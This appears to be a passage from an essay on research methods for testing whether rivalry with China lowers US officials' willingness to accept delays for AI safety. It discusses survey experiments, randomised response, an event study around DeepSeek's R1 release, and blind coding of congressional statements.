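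For AI, the accident could be a typhoon. Forecasters give it an even chance of hitting the data centre where a Chinese company is training its best model. In one version it hits and puts the company nine months behind, and in the other it misses and the company stays three months behind. The text needs to state the even chance. When Dafoe and colleagues had a lottery decide who got free childcare at a company, some differences in beliefs about the company remained, possibly because winners assumed there were more places than losers did.

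Officials might also see a typhoon as a temporary setback and react less than they would to a lasting Chinese weakness. The result would apply to gaps caused by bad luck, but perhaps not to gaps caused by chip controls or copying. Running both the plain version and the typhoon version would show whether the result depends much on the method.

Dafoe and colleagues also advise measuring the belief that the text is supposed to change. The gaps stated in the two versions differ by six months, but some people skim or don't accept the premise, so the average belief about the gap might differ by only five. Dividing the thirty-day difference in acceptable delay by five months gives six days of delay per month of perceived gap. This calculation is valid only if the text affected the answers solely by changing this belief.

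### Guarded answers

Officials may answer strategically. Someone who expects the results to appear in the newspapers might claim to accept no delay, to look tough on China or help defeat a real bill. *Elite Experiments* (2021), an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, warns that elites may give the politically correct answer when asked directly. An experiment reduces this risk because each person sees one version and doesn't know what the other groups read. If everyone understates the acceptable delay by 20 days, the difference between the groups stays the same, but it changes if people understate the delay by more when they read that China is close.

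In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people change their answers to please researchers. Telling some of their more than 12,000 participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the measured effects. But online participants have little to gain from a study's outcome, whereas an official may care a great deal about AI policy.

Researchers could use randomised response for the question about an agreement with China. This is one of the methods in EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists. Each participant privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully on anything else. No one can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but if 40 percent answer "yes", about 35 percent must support the agreement. The added randomness more than doubles the number of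 participants needed, which is a serious drawback with elite samples. Some officials may also distrust the method or not follow the instructions.

### From answers to decisions

A survey measures first impressions, while a real decision involves briefings, colleagues and lobbyists. Friedman found that officials' first impressions were far too confident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true less than 60 percent of the time. Opposite versions of the same question produced probabilities that added up to 110 percent instead of 100, so half the participants should estimate the chance that the US loses its lead, and the other half the chance that the US keeps its lead.

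Overconfidence may make participants' answers unstable, though it doesn't invalidate a measure of perceived cost. When Friedman gave some participants two minutes of reading about their predecessors' overconfidence, they became more cautious and more accurate. Researchers could give the same reading to half of their participants. If the effect of the gap were much smaller in that half, the effect measured without the reading would be a poor guide to what officials would do after a careful briefing.

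Officials might also reject a delay because they think voters would punish them for it. Kertzer and colleagues found that foreign policy elites see the public as more isolationist than it is, so they may misjudge opinion on AI too. Asking participants what share of voters would accept a 90-day delay would help distinguish this worry from fear of China.

Researchers could make the answers matter by promising to send each group's average to a congressional committee. Participants would probably think harder, but they would also have more reason to answer strategically. Comparing answers with later votes or releases would be more convincing, but it requires names, which will make participants more guarded. No version of the survey avoids both problems, so the results need to be checked against behaviour.

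### Before and after a surprise release

A surprise Chinese release changes beliefs about the gap between American and Chinese AI without researchers having to intervene. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. If rivalry makes restraint look like a greater disadvantage, members of Congress should have become more opposed to AI safety rules soon after the release.

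Researchers could run an event study of statements by members of Congress in the three months before and after the release of R1, using the members' statements about other technology rules as a comparison. If opposition rose from 30 to 45 percent of statements about AI rules, and from 30 to 40 percent of statements about privacy or social media rules, the estimated effect of R1 would be 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. The study should include only members who served throughout, because a new Congress had convened on 3 January.

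Unfortunately, R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, when he also revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. The revocation gave Republicans a new reason to oppose AI rules in particular, and the comparison with privacy rules can't remove its effect. R1 could also violate information equivalence, as a survey text can, because it changed more than the perceived gap. It seemed cheap to train, and anyone could download it, which could make limits on American companies look less useful even to someone who didn't care who was ahead.

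An event also affects only people who notice it. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with two real government announcements on the same subjects. The experiments changed attitudes, but the announcements had a visible effect only among people who had been exposed to the news. Most members of Congress will have heard of DeepSeek, but many may not have thought about what it meant for safety rules.

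A survey that is already running when the next surprise comes would give better evidence. If a different random 50 of 1,000 officials answered each week, the survey would last 20 weeks. A release halfway through would leave 200 answers from the four weeks before it and 200 from the four weeks after, enough to detect a change of about 17 days in the acceptable delay. The comparison would show the combined short-term effect of the release and other news, but not which belief had changed or how long the effect would last. There may also be no surprise in those 20 weeks.

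### Coding debates blind

The other check on behaviour uses the record of what legislators say. Counting mentions of China is not enough, because a count would treat speakers as making the same argument whatever they thought of safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee at the same hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Neither remark shows what the speaker thought of safety rules. In his farewell address that January, President Biden said that America and not China had to lead in AI, but also warned that without safeguards it could create new threats.

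Two coders should read each passage independently and record whether the speaker supports a particular limit on AI, whether the limit is unilateral or conditional, and what reasons the speaker gives. They should not see the date or the speaker's name or party, because a coder who knows that a Republican spoke a week after DeepSeek released R1 may read fear of China into an ambiguous sentence. Separate coders could judge the speaker's position from a copy with the references to China blanked out, although this won't work for arguments that make no sense without them.

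Researchers then have to check that the coders agree more often than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each find the China argument in 30 percent of passages, they would agree on 58 percent of passages by chance. If they actually agree on 85 percent, κ is 0.27 / 0.42, or 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is usable, but the coding instructions probably need to be clearer.

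Coding legislators' statements can show how often they use China as an argument against restraint, whether they use it mainly against unilateral limits, and whether it becomes more common after a Chinese AI release, but not whether they believe it. Their earlier records offer a partial test. If members who cite China today opposed technology rules just as often before 2017, when American fears of losing the AI race began, the argument probably didn't change their votes. Members who say nothing are missing from the record, including any who privately doubt the argument.

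### Results that would count against the claim

Before the study, researchers should write down which results would count against the claim. Three facts and four questions give 12 comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. The main test should therefore be the effect of the capability gap on the acceptable delay.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| **The acceptable delay is about the same at both gaps** | Rivalry has little effect on this decision |
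| **The acceptable delay is longer when China is closer** | Rivalry increases support for restraint, the opposite of the claim |
| **The perceived cost rises, but the acceptable delay doesn't fall** | Officials see a higher cost and accept it |
| **The acceptable delay falls, but the perceived cost doesn't rise** | Something other than fear of losing the lead changed their minds |
| **The effect disappears in the typhoon version** | Other beliefs about China or AI probably caused it |
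| **Support for an agreement rises when China is closer** | Competition can push rivals towards coordination |

The last result is compatible with the claim, which concerns only unilateral restraint.

A measured difference of zero would be good evidence against the claim only in a large study. With 63 people per group, the margin of error is about 21 days, so the true effect could still be a reduction of 20 days. With 565 per group, the margin is 7 days. If researchers had decided beforehand that an effect under 10 days was too small to matter for policy, a result of zero in the larger study would be good evidence against the claim for this rule and these officials.

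The survey might find a 30-day effect while the behavioural checks show no change in legislators' positions after several surprise releases. In that case, answers to hypothetical questions might exaggerate the effect, or the releases might not have changed what legislators believed about the gap. Researchers could check the second explanation by asking legislators about the gap before and after the next release.
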